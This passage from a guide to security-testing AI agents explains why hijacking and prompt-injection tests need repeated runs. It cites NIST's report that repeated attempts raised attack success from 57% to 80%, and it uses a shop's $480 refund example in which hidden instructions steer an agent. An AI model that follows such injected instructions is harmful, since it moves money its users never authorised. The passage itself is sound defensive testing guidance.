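A payment system with a fixed limit should give the same answer to the same call every time, so a tester can learn a lot from one direct call. A model, by contrast, may refuse an instruction in one run and follow it in the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs. It cites 60,000 attempts at programming tasks in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points.

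An attacker can also try more than once. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports a test in which five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 80%. The tested model dates from October 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success against any agent whose choices vary. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 independent attempts.

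An attack that fails 25 times in a row may still work. An attack with a true success rate of 11% would fail all 25 attempts about one time in 20. For a tool that can move money, the shop may want hundreds of runs.

Because each case is run repeatedly, the choice of credentials also affects how many runs the test needs. At 25 runs per case, maker credentials require 15 × 25 = 375 hostile runs. End-user credentials require 150 for the six cases that depend on the model, plus the few checks under the junior employee's account.

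*DUMA-Bench* (2026) uses a stricter measure than the average, which estimates the chance that an agent behaves correctly in all of k runs:

chance of k correct runs = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number of correct ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the shop's agent resists an attack in 18 of 20 runs, its average success rate is 90%, but its estimated chance of resisting the attack five times in a row is 55%.

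A few runs may be enough to compare two models overall, because the total over many cases can stay steady while individual cases change. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases three times, and the total number of successes was fairly stable, with the count varying by at most one in 27 of 30 categories. But the shop cares about particular cases, such as the $480 refund. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends reporting the worst result and the frequency of serious failures along with the average.

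### Is a strong model-level test enough?

Models differed widely in the Dynatrace experiments, so a company might reasonably hope to skip most of this work by choosing one that resists nearly every attack.

But suppose the junior employee asks for the $480 refund without trying to trick the model, and the tool uses the team lead's credentials. The model receives an ordinary request from a real employee and has no reason to refuse unless someone has told it about her limit. A model that passes every prompt injection test could still issue the refund. A better model wouldn't have prevented the ServiceNow impersonation flaw either.

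A low attack success rate also depends on who was attacking. In NIST's experiments, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the simulated office, while a new attack designed for the model being tested succeeded 81% of the time. NIST later helped analyse a public competition in which participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once.

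Kim and colleagues argue that combining a model with ordinary software creates risks that defences on single components can't remove. For the shop, a model test is most useful in the six cases where the team lead is signed in and a hidden instruction asks for something he is allowed to do.

### Limits on testing a hosted platform

Cloud vendors generally let customers test their own accounts but forbid attempts to reach other customers' data or overload shared services. The shop should read the current terms before it starts. A tester can stay within such rules by opening two accounts and looking for leaks between them. Repeating Unit 42's download of Google's private software images would be much riskier legally, even though the original download produced one of the more important findings about Agent Engine.

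Some parts of a hosted platform stay hidden even when the vendor allows testing. Customers can't read the code of Copilot Studio's prompt injection filter or inspect how Google now separates Dialogflow agents. They can only try inputs and watch the results, so when an attack fails, they can't tell which layer stopped it. The model may have refused, or a filter may have removed the text first. The attack may start to work if the vendor later changes whichever layer stopped it.

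Traces help only where the platform provides them or a substitute, such as Copilot Studio's conversation transcripts. For anything the platform doesn't log, the payment provider's own record is better evidence than the agent's reply.

Hosted services also change without the customer doing anything. AWS withdrew its first fix for DNS lookups in AgentCore's sandbox mode, so a customer who had tested the fixed version could have been left with an outdated report that the problem was gone.

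Every result therefore needs a date, the name of the model and a copy of the settings. The shop could run its three direct calls as the junior employee every night, since they cost almost nothing. It could repeat the model-dependent cases monthly and whenever it learns of a new model, tool description or platform release.
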